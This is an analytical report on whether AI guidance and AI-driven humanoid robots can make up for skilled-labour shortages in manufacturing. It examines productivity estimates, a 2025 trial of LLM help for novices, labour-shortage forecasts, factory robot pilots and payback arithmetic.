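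Breaking Defense (2025) quoted a remark about the Navy's Ship OS programme that "We have to prove the value". Once that is done, the companies are supposed to take over the running costs. The useful test would be to compare submarine delays at yards that have Ship OS with delays at yards that get it later. The Navy plans to expand the software in stages, so it could do this if it records delays at every yard before the software arrives.

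## Can AI guidance stand in for skilled workers?

Most industrial AI helps the people who plan and supervise production. A more ambitious idea is to give inexperienced workers an AI model that watches the job through a camera and tells them what to do at each step. If this worked, a country short of skilled workers could get by with ordinary ones. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI help seemed to get novices further through unfamiliar hands-on work but did not increase the share who finished it. The largest forecasts of what guidance could do assume much better AI than the trial used, and that knowledge explains most of the difference between the best workers and firms and ordinary ones.

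### What skilled workers know

A machinist can hear when a cutting tool starts to vibrate and will leave a rippled surface. A welder watches the pool of molten metal and changes speed as it spreads. A toolmaker knows roughly how far a certain steel will spring back after the press opens, and shapes the die to allow for it. A maintenance technician has to work out why a machine has stopped, sometimes in a way it never has before.

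Jesh Ramesh (2026), an engineer who used to look after maintenance at ten plants of an American pulp and paper company, describes one such technician, whom he calls Craig, in the policy journal *American Affairs*. After 30 years in the job, Craig can tell that a bearing is about to fail from the pitch of its squeal or from a particular vibration he feels through a steel walkway. He knows which parts have been replaced, which alterations were never added to the drawings, and which methods in the manual no longer suit the machine. He often finds the fault before a younger colleague has found the right drawing.

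The manual is little help because the mill has changed the machine so much. Some American paper machines have frames about a hundred years old, but almost every other important part is newer. Nobody hurried to write the changes down, because Craig could always explain why the mill had stopped using a lubricant or why a belt didn't match the parts list. He is now close to retirement, and the mill has no one to replace him.

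AI could take over some of this knowledge more easily than the rest. The reason for an odd belt can be written in one sentence, and software that transcribed repair jobs and searched old work orders could collect thousands of such facts. Software can also learn the sound of a failing bearing if a sensor is in the right place. *The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month* (Podgortsev, 2026) describes a failure that nobody had thought to fit sensors for. Craig has an advantage here because he walks past the whole machine every day. His manual skill is the hardest thing to pass on, because a novice who knows exactly which bearing to change can still fit it badly.

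Process knowledge is also hard to transfer between factories. Brian Potter, who writes about construction and manufacturing, points out in *The Origins of Efficiency* that firms have to adapt a technology each time they move it to another plant, which takes time and money. *The Long March of Process*, a review in American Affairs, adds that a country that has lost such knowledge cannot rederive it from first principles and has to relearn it by making things. Apple spent enormous sums training its suppliers when it moved production to China. An AI system trained on one mill's repairs would need similar adapting before it was much use in another.

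People who sell AI to manufacturers agree that this knowledge matters. Saville (2026), whose company, CloudNC, sells software to machine shops, makes the case in the title of his article, *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge*. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang recently told the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, that firms need to preserve skilled workers' expertise before they retire. Neither is neutral, but Craig's mill is in the position they describe.

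Recording skilled workers' knowledge depends on their cooperation. Managers who film Craig at work are asking him to give away the knowledge that makes him hard to replace. He may be happy to do it in his last year at work, but a 45-year-old colleague has good reason to want something in return.

### The case for a tenfold gain

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the boldest argument for AI guidance in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect AI to automate thinking before it automates physical work. In between, people would do the physical work under AI direction. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

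Workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone, and AI would advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and it would coordinate the many people on a complicated project, changing the plan as the work went on. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold, from three sources:

- Better workers, about 2x. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI could bring everyone close to that level or beyond it.
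- Better-run firms, about 3x. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- More manual workers, about 2x. People whose desk jobs AI had taken over would move to physical work.

Multiplied together these give 12, which they round to 10. Each factor has something behind it, and each is probably too high for factories.

#### Better workers

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people in mostly manual jobs. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average output. On a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 times the average, and the figure from another study is 1.9. Only about one worker in 740 is that productive, so to double output, AI would have to make the typical worker at least as productive as the best of 740.

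Skilled workers are fast partly because of what they know, but also because of their dexterity, strength, eyesight and effort, which instructions do little to improve. In many factories, the worker's speed doesn't limit output anyway. If a machine takes ten minutes to cut a part, a machinist who can load it in half the time will mostly spend the time saved waiting.

Critics say the estimate may be too low because it assumes that productivity follows a bell curve, which rules out workers many times better than average. If real differences in productivity have a much longer tail, raising everyone to the level of the best would produce a gain of far more than 2x. Defenders reply that studies of measured output usually find something like a bell curve, and that very lopsided results appear mostly in elite knowledge work.

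Both may be right about different jobs. One person packing boxes is unlikely to be ten times as fast as another, but a diagnostician can be ten times as fast as a colleague. Ramesh says an unplanned hour of downtime can cost a paper mill hundreds of thousands of dollars in output, or even millions. If Craig takes one hour to find a fault that would take an ordinary crew eight, and each hour costs $300,000, he saves $2.1 million in output. This does little to support the case for tenfold growth, however, because a mill that stands idle for 10 percent of the year would produce only 11 percent more if it never stopped.

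#### Better-run firms

Drawing on three papers about productivity differences between firms, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that an average firm would gain 1.7x to 3.7x by moving up two standard deviations, into roughly the top 2 percent. They use two standard deviations rather than three because AI without advanced robots would do less to improve things like the quality of a firm's equipment.

That adjustment is sensible but may not go far enough, since a firm can look productive without being well run. Suppose a second bracket factory has ten workers, like the first, and equally good managers, but twice as many machines. It makes 8 brackets an hour instead of 5 and sells them to aircraft makers, who pay $22.50 each instead of $18. Its revenue per hour is $180 and the first factory's is $90, so it looks twice as productive even though it is no better managed. Economists can allow for the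 machines by measuring TFP, but most business records show revenue, not numbers of parts, so charging higher prices can still make a firm look more efficient.

The factor is also smaller for two other reasons. Some top firms lead because they have the largest market share and can spread their fixed costs over more items, an advantage that firms can't all have at once. Well-run firms also tend to hire and train better workers, so multiplying 3x for firms by 2x for workers counts some of the effect of better workers twice.

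Some firms still know how to run plants better than others. In the 1980s General Motors pursued full automation, while Toyota relied more on its workers and its lean production system and got better results with less advanced machinery. If AI could teach ordinary plants to run like Toyota's, the gain might be large. But so far, American plants that use more AI software have been slightly less productive than similar plants, and some have dropped good management routines after adopting it.

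#### More manual workers

A doubling of the manual workforce is less far-fetched than it sounds. Close to half of American manufacturing workers do production, repair or moving work, and 47 percent have desk jobs. If AI did all the desk work and everyone with a desk job moved to the factory floor, the number of manual workers would roughly double.

They would need machines to work on, though. A common rule of thumb in economics is that, if the machines stay the same, output rises with the number of workers raised to the power of labour's share of value added. That share is about 0.38 in American manufacturing, so doubling the workers gives:

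2^0.38 ≈ 1.3

Output rises by 30 percent instead of doubling. The rule fits some plants much better than others. A paper mill already runs day and night, and a second crew would mostly get in the way of the first. The bracket factory runs one shift, so its machines are idle for more than three quarters of the week. Ten more people working evenings could double its output without any new machines. The gain from extra workers therefore depends heavily on how many factories run only one shift.

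Here is what happens to the total under more cautious assumptions:

| Source of gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2x | Half of the best workers' lead is knowledge | 1.5x |
| Better-run firms | 3x | Half of the top firms' lead is knowledge | 2x |
| More manual workers | 2x | No new machines or extra shifts | 1.3x |
| All three | 12x, rounded to 10x | | about 4x |

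The halves are guesses, chosen to show how quickly the product shrinks. With extra shifts everywhere, the total would be 6x. Even 4x would be a very large gain, and that figure also assumes that AI can pass on everything words and pictures can convey, that people follow its advice, and that plants can get four times as much steel. Davidson and Hadshar say the speed of the change would depend on human adaptability and regulation.

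### A trial with 153 novices

The argument so far assumes that the AI is good enough to guide workers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how the AI of the time affected novices' performance. The study took place in a biology laboratory, not a factory, but the work had much in common with skilled manual jobs. Novices had to keep their hands steady, use unfamiliar equipment and follow long procedures in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

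Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI, specifically the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The assessors didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

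The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), which is no meaningful difference.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its margin of error runs from about a quarter of the other group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so AI help could have doubled a novice's chances. Other results suggest a modest gain. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including one where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing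 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

Participants got good step-by-step instructions from the models for routine procedures. The AI group also placed its orders sooner, but it was no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often chose the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what the hands should be doing.

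During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Factory managers who are surveyed before they have tried AI guidance could likewise be too hopeful about it.

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and better models make fewer wrong recommendations, so a repeat of the trial today would probably show a larger benefit. The size of the increase is hard to guess, because better reasoning helps less with physical technique, which participants used YouTube to learn. Participants had to describe what was going wrong, and although 60 percent uploaded pictures, pictures are a clumsy way to ask about a movement. A system that watched the work continuously, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, could correct a novice's grip or angle.

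A factory would be an easier setting in some ways. A new mechanic has colleagues to ask and does many jobs repeatedly, while the participants worked alone on tasks they had never seen. The consultancy BCG finds that less experienced maintenance technicians take much longer over routine tasks, which lengthens stoppages. The models helped most with routine tasks. Guidance that brought a second-year mechanic closer to the level of a tenth-year one on ordinary repairs would be useful, even if Craig still had to come in for the unusual ones.

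### How many skilled workers are missing?

Politicians and vendors most often cite a forecast of 1.9 million unfilled jobs. Deloitte (2024) and the Manufacturing Institute, an affiliate of the National Association of Manufacturers, forecast that American manufacturers could need as many as 3.8 million workers between 2024 and 2033 and leave half of those jobs unfilled. According to the trade magazine Food Manufacturing, their researchers surveyed more than 200 manufacturers online, interviewed more than ten senior executives and gathered existing data on labour supply and demand.

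*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the forecast's 3.8 million jobs as "being created". Most of them must instead be replacements for people who retire or leave, because creating that many jobs would enlarge a workforce of about 13 million by 29 percent. The 1.9 million figure applies only if manufacturers fail to deal with their workforce problems.

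The reasoning also relied on growth in the industry, which hasn't happened so far. CSIS reports that manufacturers have cut about 70,000 jobs since the tariffs of April 2025 and that manufacturing employment has fallen for three years in a row, to below its pre-pandemic level. CSIS treats the decline as a sign that the country lacks the workers it needs to reindustrialise, but employment would also fall if factories needed fewer people.

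Economists' main objection, which Helper makes, is that employers may be short of welders at $20 an hour but not at $28. Armstrong's *Survivors and Startups* (2021), an MIT researcher's study of individual manufacturers, calls the skills gap a "common explanation" for firms' trouble in hiring. The earlier edition of the Deloitte forecast suggests that this may not be the whole explanation. It predicted 2.1 million unfilled jobs by 2030, and according to Albany CEO's *US Manufacturing Skills Gap Could Leave As Many As 2.1 Million Jobs* (2021), manufacturers said that finding the right people had become 36 percent harder since 2018, although the number of available workers had nearly doubled. Either very few of the newly unemployed had the skills, or many of them didn't want the jobs on the terms offered, which is easy to believe during a pandemic.

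Higher pay would not add much to the price of most goods. Production workers' pay is about 9 cents of each dollar of goods that American factories ship, so a 20 percent raise for all of them would add less than 2 cents. But a firm that competes with Chinese prices may be unable to absorb even that increase. And if every plant in a town raises its wages, some of the money only moves welders from one plant to another.

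The people who answer these surveys also have an interest in the result. The Manufacturing Institute's *Manufacturers Need as Many as 3.8 Million New Employees by 2033* reports that 65 percent of manufacturers named attracting and keeping workers as their main problem, but that figure comes from the National Association of Manufacturers' own outlook survey. Employers gain when governments pay for training, and Deloitte advises employers on hiring and training. This doesn't make the shortage imaginary, but it does make 1.9 million a poor estimate of how many workers AI would have to replace. No one will be able to check the estimate in 2033 either, because firms that can't fill a job eventually stop advertising it, buy a machine or move the work elsewhere.

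Huxiu's introduction to Ramesh's article cites an estimate, disclosed by the Ministry of Education in 2026, that China was short of more than 10 million highly skilled workers in the digital economy and smart manufacturing in 2025. That is over five times the American figure, in a country with about eight times as many factory employees. But the Chinese estimate covers software as well as factories, so the two numbers are little help in judging which country has the worse shortage. Skills shortages are not unique to the United States, and Chinese factories have the same use for AI guidance and, in many cases, the same reasons to buy it.

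### Why automation needs more repair workers

The wage argument is weakest for maintenance. A factory can hire a machine operator this month by paying more, but most millwrights, who install and repair heavy machinery, need an apprenticeship of up to four years and then have to learn the plant. The factory can't hire a second person with 30 years' experience of Craig's machines at any wage, although higher pay might persuade him to delay retiring.

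Ramesh argues that automation makes this worse, an effect he calls the automation paradox. To save on operators, a factory installs more machines, with more motors, sensors, bearings and gears that all need maintenance. Machines do production work well because it is repetitive and structured, but people still do the repairs, which are neither. A company can expand production by spending money, but its capacity for repairs depends on how many experienced technicians live within commuting distance. Zitz (2026) also writes, in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, that automation moves demand from operators to technicians and trainers.

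Official figures support part of this. Ramesh cites the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted 547,300 industrial machinery mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights in 2025 and expects their number to grow by 14 percent, or about 77,000, by 2035, much faster than employment in general. The bureau also expects around 51,900 openings a year, fewer than 8,000 of them due to growth. The rest come from people who retire or change occupation, so factories will be looking for mechanics mainly to replace those who leave. Those workers would be leaving with or without more robots. In North Carolina, the share of manufacturing workers aged 55 or over rose from about 12 percent in 1994 to 30 percent in 2024.

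Automation can need more mechanics and still save a lot of labour. American factories installed about 38,500 robots in 2025, which would make 385,000 over ten years at the same rate. Even if all 77,000 additional mechanics looked after only those robots, each would have five, and if a robot does one person's job, five operators would leave for every mechanic who arrived. Most of those mechanics will work on other machines, so the saving is probably larger. The paradox still matters because an automated plant depends more on a few people who take years to train, and all five robots may stand still when the mechanic is away.

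Ramesh's industry, pulp and paper, is an extreme case. Mechanics make up more than 10 percent of its workforce, according to BCG, while installation, maintenance and repair jobs of every kind make up 4.4 percent of manufacturing employment. The trade magazine Paper Advance writes in *The Hidden Cost of Losing Mastery in Pulp and Paper Mills* that when experienced people leave, breakdowns tend to increase, quality becomes harder to hold, maintenance costs climb, and managers eventually start calling the mill uncompetitive. A plant with newer machines and good drawings should suffer less.

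Hands-on work has generally persisted despite automation. Deloitte finds that production, maintenance, logistics and site-safety jobs have made up the same share of employment for 15 years, about 40 percent in mining, construction and heavy manufacturing. AI may change this, but there is no sign yet that it has begun to.

Ramesh suggests several remedies, including AI that assists technicians, companies that sell maintenance as a service to many plants, and machines that do some of their own maintenance. He has a commercial interest because he now develops maintenance technology, but he doesn't claim that any of these can replace technicians soon. He also blames investors, who prefer software and new factories to the costly upkeep of old ones. Spending on factory construction in the United States rose from an annual rate of about $80 billion in 2020 to more than $200 billion in 2025, but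 the supply of mechanics did not grow to match.

Assisting technicians looks like the most promising use of AI guidance in factories, because shortening a stoppage can save so much money. If an AI assistant cut a six-hour stoppage to four at a mill that loses $300,000 of output an hour, it would save output worth $600,000. The mill could make up some of that output later, and the lost profit would be less than the output's value, but one such incident a year might still pay for the system. A novice wouldn't need Craig's skill to achieve this, only enough help to find his notes, rule out the common faults and call the right person sooner.

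Guidance could also reduce the supply of skilled workers if managers use it carelessly. Apprentices learn on easy jobs, which are the ones AI can do or explain first. Tsipursky (2026), in *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships*, tells machine shops to distinguish between automating beginners' tasks and eliminating their jobs. AI can already help write the programs that control a machine tool's movements, which used to be practice for new machinists, and a shop that stops hiring beginners will have nobody to promote when its experienced machinists retire. Tsipursky wants shops to use the software to start beginners on real cutting earlier. Training beginners this way costs more in the first year than not hiring them, and a small shop may reasonably worry that a bigger employer will hire them away once they are skilled.

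## How well do AI-driven robots work in factories today?

AI that guides workers still leaves the physical work to them. Robot makers want AI to do that work too, and as of late 2026 their robots can do single repetitive jobs in working factories, mostly picking up parts and putting them down elsewhere. BMW, which is testing humanoid robots, and UBTech, a Chinese company that makes them, both acknowledge that the robots are slower than people. Some Chinese companies report trials in which a robot was faster than a worker at one station. Companies have published much more about how many parts their robots moved than about how often the robots failed or what each part cost.

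### How a robot learns a movement

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. To make it load a steel panel, the engineer sets where the gripper closes, the path it follows and where it opens, and builds a fixture that holds every panel in the same place. The robot can repeat this cycle for years with great precision. But if a panel arrives two centimetres too far left, the gripper misses it or hits its edge. Sensors help only with the deviations the engineer foresaw. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of early car-plant robots, whose if-then rules could not handle worn tools or unexpected obstacles.

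Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produces movements. Developers usually train it in stages:

1. The network learns from a huge collection of pictures and text, so that it can match a phrase like "the bracket on the left" to an object in an image.
2. People demonstrate the job, often by steering the robot by remote control, while the system records what the cameras saw and how the arms and fingers moved.
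3. Training adjusts the network until the movement it predicts from each image is close to the one the person made.
4. Some developers then let the robot practise by trial and error, in a simulation or with real objects.

A trained robot takes an image, calculates a short movement, carries it out and takes another image. It can therefore follow a panel that has moved, but it is less predictable than a programmed robot, which makes the same movement every time. Each movement of a trained robot is an estimate, and the estimate is sometimes bad. Small errors also build up, because a hand that drifts off course gives the cameras a view that no demonstration covered, so the next estimate is likely to be worse.

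A factory can also add machine-learned vision to a conventional robot arm and leave the arm's movements mostly programmed. The assembly line with 3D vision that the World Economic Forum described used conventional arms.

### Why hands are harder than legs

Walking and finding a route are becoming mature skills for humanoid robots, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Repeatedly grasping, turning and assembling things without losing precision is harder.

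One reason is that robots often fail with unfamiliar objects. In September, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, as Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed it in only 9 percent. Better data made a large difference, but a factory would not accept a worker who failed at nearly half of all new tasks. Factories are easier in one way, because the same parts arrive every day, so the 56 percent is a better guide to how robots perform when the job changes.

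Soft materials are harder for robots to handle than rigid ones because they have no fixed shape. A steel panel looks the same in every picture apart from its position, while cloth can fold in countless ways and stretches if the robot pulls too hard. Lou Lingtong, general manager of Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots load sewing machines, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu.

In fine assembly, parts often have to fit within a fraction of a millimetre, and the robot's own hand may block the camera at the moment of contact. A person plugging in a connector can feel whether it has clicked into place or jammed, but a robot needs touch sensors in its fingers to do this. Elon Musk told investors in October that the fingers of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, must be soft enough for delicate objects and still withstand constant wear, since they cannot heal like human skin. Lambert (2026)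 reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla's engineers also worry about the reliability of the hand's custom gears.

Enough training data would reduce all of these problems, but such data are scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, whereas hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers while they work. Tesla receives driving data every day from cars with its driver-assistance software, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". According to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), a Chinese report on the same call, Tesla's managers said the robots will start from human data and then improve through practice in simulations and the real world.

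Chinese local governments and companies are building similar centres on a smaller scale. One in Cixi, a manufacturing town in Zhejiang province, opened in May with 40 robots and expects to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day, a little over two hours per robot. At the same rate, 10,000 robots would collect more training hours in two days than the Cixi centre would in a year. But Tesla would have to build those robots before anyone knows whether their hands are good enough to sell.

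Training robots in simulation is cheaper than training them on physical machines, and it works well for walking. It is less reliable for handling cloth or tight-fitting parts, because a tiny error in the simulated friction can make a grip hold in simulation but slip in reality.

### Humanoids in car plants

Carmakers are the main Western customers for humanoid robots. *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from August, describes most of the projects below.

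| Carmaker | Robot | Job | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, South Carolina | Figure 03 | Sorting parts into trolleys | Testing; slower than people |
| BMW, Leipzig | AEON, from Hexagon | Repetitive tasks | Pilot due from summer |
| Mercedes-Benz | Apollo, from Apptronik | Handling and sorting parts | Testing |
| Hyundai | Boston Dynamics humanoid | Arranging parts for assembly workers | Planned |
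| Tesla | Optimus | Work in Tesla's own factories | Early production |

Nearly all of these jobs involve taking parts to the people or machines that will use them. None of the carmakers has announced a humanoid robot that assembles a car.

BMW has published the most about how AI-driven robots perform in its factories. In 2025, Figure's previous model, Figure 02, worked for months in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It moved sheet-metal parts from racks to a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The Miami Herald reports that the pilot used just two robots.

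Figure's robot had to place three parts at a time, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads. Over 1,250 hours, that is 24 loads an hour, or one every 150 seconds. Figure says the job required a complete cycle in 84 seconds, so the robot averaged about 56 percent of the required pace. The robot itself may not have been slow, because it may have had to wait for the line, and the hours may include tests and stops. Figure could settle the matter by publishing the cycle times, but it gives only its targets for speed, accuracy and human interventions, not its results.

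The accuracy target was more than 99 percent of loads correct in each shift. At 240 loads per shift, a robot could miss two and still meet the target, although Figure also aimed for no interventions. The most common hardware failure was in the forearm, and Figure redesigned its electronics for the next model.

The pilot's direct savings were small. At $30 an hour, 1,250 hours of a worker's time cost $37,500, which would not pay for much of the engineering. BMW ran the pilot to learn, and the results evidently encouraged the company, because it invited Figure back. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka), the company says the first project showed that humanoid robots can safely do precise, repeatable work under real production conditions.

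In June, reporters watched the new robot take a part from a box, put it in a trolley and pull the trolley across the floor. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told them the robots are "still slower than humans" but advancing fast. Sorting parts into trolleys is common in car plants, so a robot that did it well could spread quickly.

BMW is also being cautious in Leipzig, where it evaluated Hexagon's robot on paper and in a laboratory, tried it briefly in the plant in December 2025 and planned another trial for April before the pilot. In July, Dittmann's *Are AI-powered robots German carmaker BMW's future?* (2026) reported that two robots were taking part in the pilot.

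Tesla has installed most of a line in Fremont, California, that could build a million Optimus robots a year. In October, Musk said that reaching that rate would take at least another year and that Tesla would deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. He said Tesla still had to improve the AI and keep the robot from wearing out after a month of use. Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus that quarter, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Musk has promised a video of the robot doing tasks nobody programmed it to do, but that would be weak evidence of its speed or lifespan.

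### Robots shipped and robots working

The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly, but most are not doing factory work. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year to the end of September, according to Counterpoint Research figures on the news site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that most of the rest were bought for entertainment.

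In January, Michael Tam, brand chief of UBTech, a leading maker of humanoid robots for factories, said its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. He said manufacturers were still racing to order the robots for fear of falling behind competitors, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech has an incentive to exaggerate its robots' productivity, so this admission is more credible than most claims in the industry. Orders driven by fear of competitors are also poor evidence that the robots are worth buying.

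UBTech took orders worth 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million) in 2025 and expected to be able to build more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026, according to Shenzhen Government Online. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says in its comment *UBTech* that UBTech's partnerships with big technology companies have not gone beyond pilots and concept tests. In late November, UBTech announced the Walker S3, which has more computing power and runs for eight hours on a battery, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). The longer battery life makes the robot easier to use for a whole shift.

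The American company Agility Robotics has had to publish its accounts because it listed on the stock market in November. Its humanoid robot, Digit, has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Sixteen robots working two shifts a day, five days a week, would reach that total in a year. Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, and sales of only $174,362 in the first half of 2026. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer has other ties to Agility, and deliveries don't begin until 2027.

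The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 Apptronik robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In a January survey cited by the Miami Herald, 13 percent of manufacturers were interested in humanoid robots, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Robot makers are also starting to see that they need a good measure of their robots' productive work. In October the Chinese company AGIBOT, which ships more humanoids than any other company, proposed one, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026).

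### Trials in Chinese garment and electronics plants

Some of the best published results come from Chinese factories, where the robots do one narrow job at a time. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric, lay them flat and line them up for sewing at several large clothing makers. The company says that with one type of product and one fabric, the robots separate the pieces successfully 97 percent of the time, and more than 98 percent of the sewing that follows meets quality standards.

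A 97 percent success rate is impressive for cloth, but a robot handling 200 pieces an hour would still fail six times an hour. If it could try again on its own, each failure would take a few seconds to fix, but if a person had to step in, one worker could look after only a handful of robots. Lou says the robots can do individual processes well but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people. He expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving them in single processes, and to start using them for several coordinated tasks between 2028 and 2030.

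In an electronics trial at a large Chinese manufacturer, the G2, an industrial robot from PIABOT Robotics, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That is one task every 12.6 seconds, a pace that many assembly workers would find hard to keep up all day.

One perfect shift is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the robot fails at a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it gets through 2,283 of them without an error is:

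(1 − *p*)^2283

For *p* = 0.13 percent, this comes to about 5 percent. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time, so the trial is consistent with any rate up to about 0.13 percent, or three faults a shift. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of faultless tasks.

The company also chose which trial to announce. A robot that failed once in 2,000 tasks would still complete about one shift in three without a mistake. To show that its error rate was below 0.01 percent, the G2 would need to complete 30,000 tasks in a row without a mistake, which is 13 shifts at the same pace. Even 13 shifts would not show the effects of wear, which appear only after months.

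The cost of three faults a shift would depend on the kind of fault. It would be trivial if the robot dropped a part and a worker picked it up, but if the robot damaged circuit boards that nobody checked until the phones were finished, three faults could cost more than the worker's wages.

Another G2 cut screw threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts on a car safety equipment line. A worker took about 18 seconds per part and the robot as little as 12.9. At that speed, output rises 40 percent, from 200 to 279 parts an hour. Xinhua puts the improvement at roughly one third, which would fit an average of about 13.5 seconds, so 12.9 was probably the robot's best time.

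The extra parts are worth something only if the next station can use them. If it can't, the factory saves only the worker's time, which comes to 15 cents a part at $30 an hour. The result would still be useful, and more convincing than a demonstration, because tapping holes is a real job and the time a worker takes to do it is known.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder's six-week payback for a $30,000 robot assumes that it works as fast as the $30-an-hour worker it replaces, 24 hours a day, which saves $720 a day. Suppose three things are less favourable:

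- The robot works at half human speed, the top of UBTech's range, so each hour is worth $15.
- The factory runs two shifts, or 16 hours a day, so the robot saves $240 a day.
- Integration, the work of fitting the robot into the line and making it safe, costs twice as much as the robot, so the total is $90,000.

The robot then takes 375 working days to pay for itself, nine times as long. That is about a year and five months for a factory that works five days a week. These three assumptions are guesses, but they are not extreme. The investment is still attractive, since many machines take longer to pay for themselves.

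Price matters more. Binder argues that humanoid robots use parts much like a car's and should cost tens of thousands of dollars once companies make them in similar numbers. But today Agility charges about $200,000 for a Digit, $20,000 to install it, and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The table shows how these prices affect the calculation.

| | Cost before it starts | Work done per day | Upkeep per day | Time to pay back |
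|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $30,000 | $720 | – | 6 weeks |
| Half speed, two shifts, integration | $90,000 | $240 | – | 1 year 5 months |
| Digit at human speed, two shifts | $220,000 | $480 | $138 | 2 years 6 months |
| Digit at half speed, two shifts | $220,000 | $240 | $138 | 8 years 4 months |

Agility assumes that a Digit lasts five years, so at half speed it would wear out before paying for itself. At full speed it would be a reasonable purchase. Customers can also rent the robot for about $8,500 a month, plus a $25,000 upfront fee. Over five years of two-shift work, that comes to nearly $26 an hour, so renting saves money over a $30-an-hour worker only if the robot is almost as fast.

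The bracket factory runs a single shift, which makes robots harder to justify. Two Digit robots working at full human speed would cost $160,000 a year over five years and replace two workers who cost $120,000 a year, which would raise the cost of each bracket from $18 to $18.40.

Supervision would also lengthen the payback time. In the $90,000 example, if the factory needed one $40-an-hour technician for every eight robots, each robot would cost $5 more an hour, and the payback time would rise from 375 days to 563. A slow robot may also be worth less than its speed suggests. On an assembly line where a car arrives every minute, a robot that needs two minutes per car would hold up the line unless a second robot worked beside it.

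The robot maker UBTech suggests that 80 percent of human efficiency could be enough because robots need no breaks or holidays, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. This argument is fair for plants that run at night. A robot working 24 hours a day at half speed does as much as a person does in 12 hours, and it might take over night shifts that are hard to fill.

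Aitu's estimate that its sewing robots pay for themselves in 18 months is the most interesting of the companies' claims, because wages are so much lower in China than in the United States. If a garment worker costs $6 an hour and the robot replaces one worker on each of two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, it would save about $37,000 in 18 months. The robot could therefore cost no more than that, including installation, which would be a very low price by American standards. However, the estimate comes from the seller, and Xinhua gives neither the price nor the wage behind it.

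### Does a factory robot need legs?

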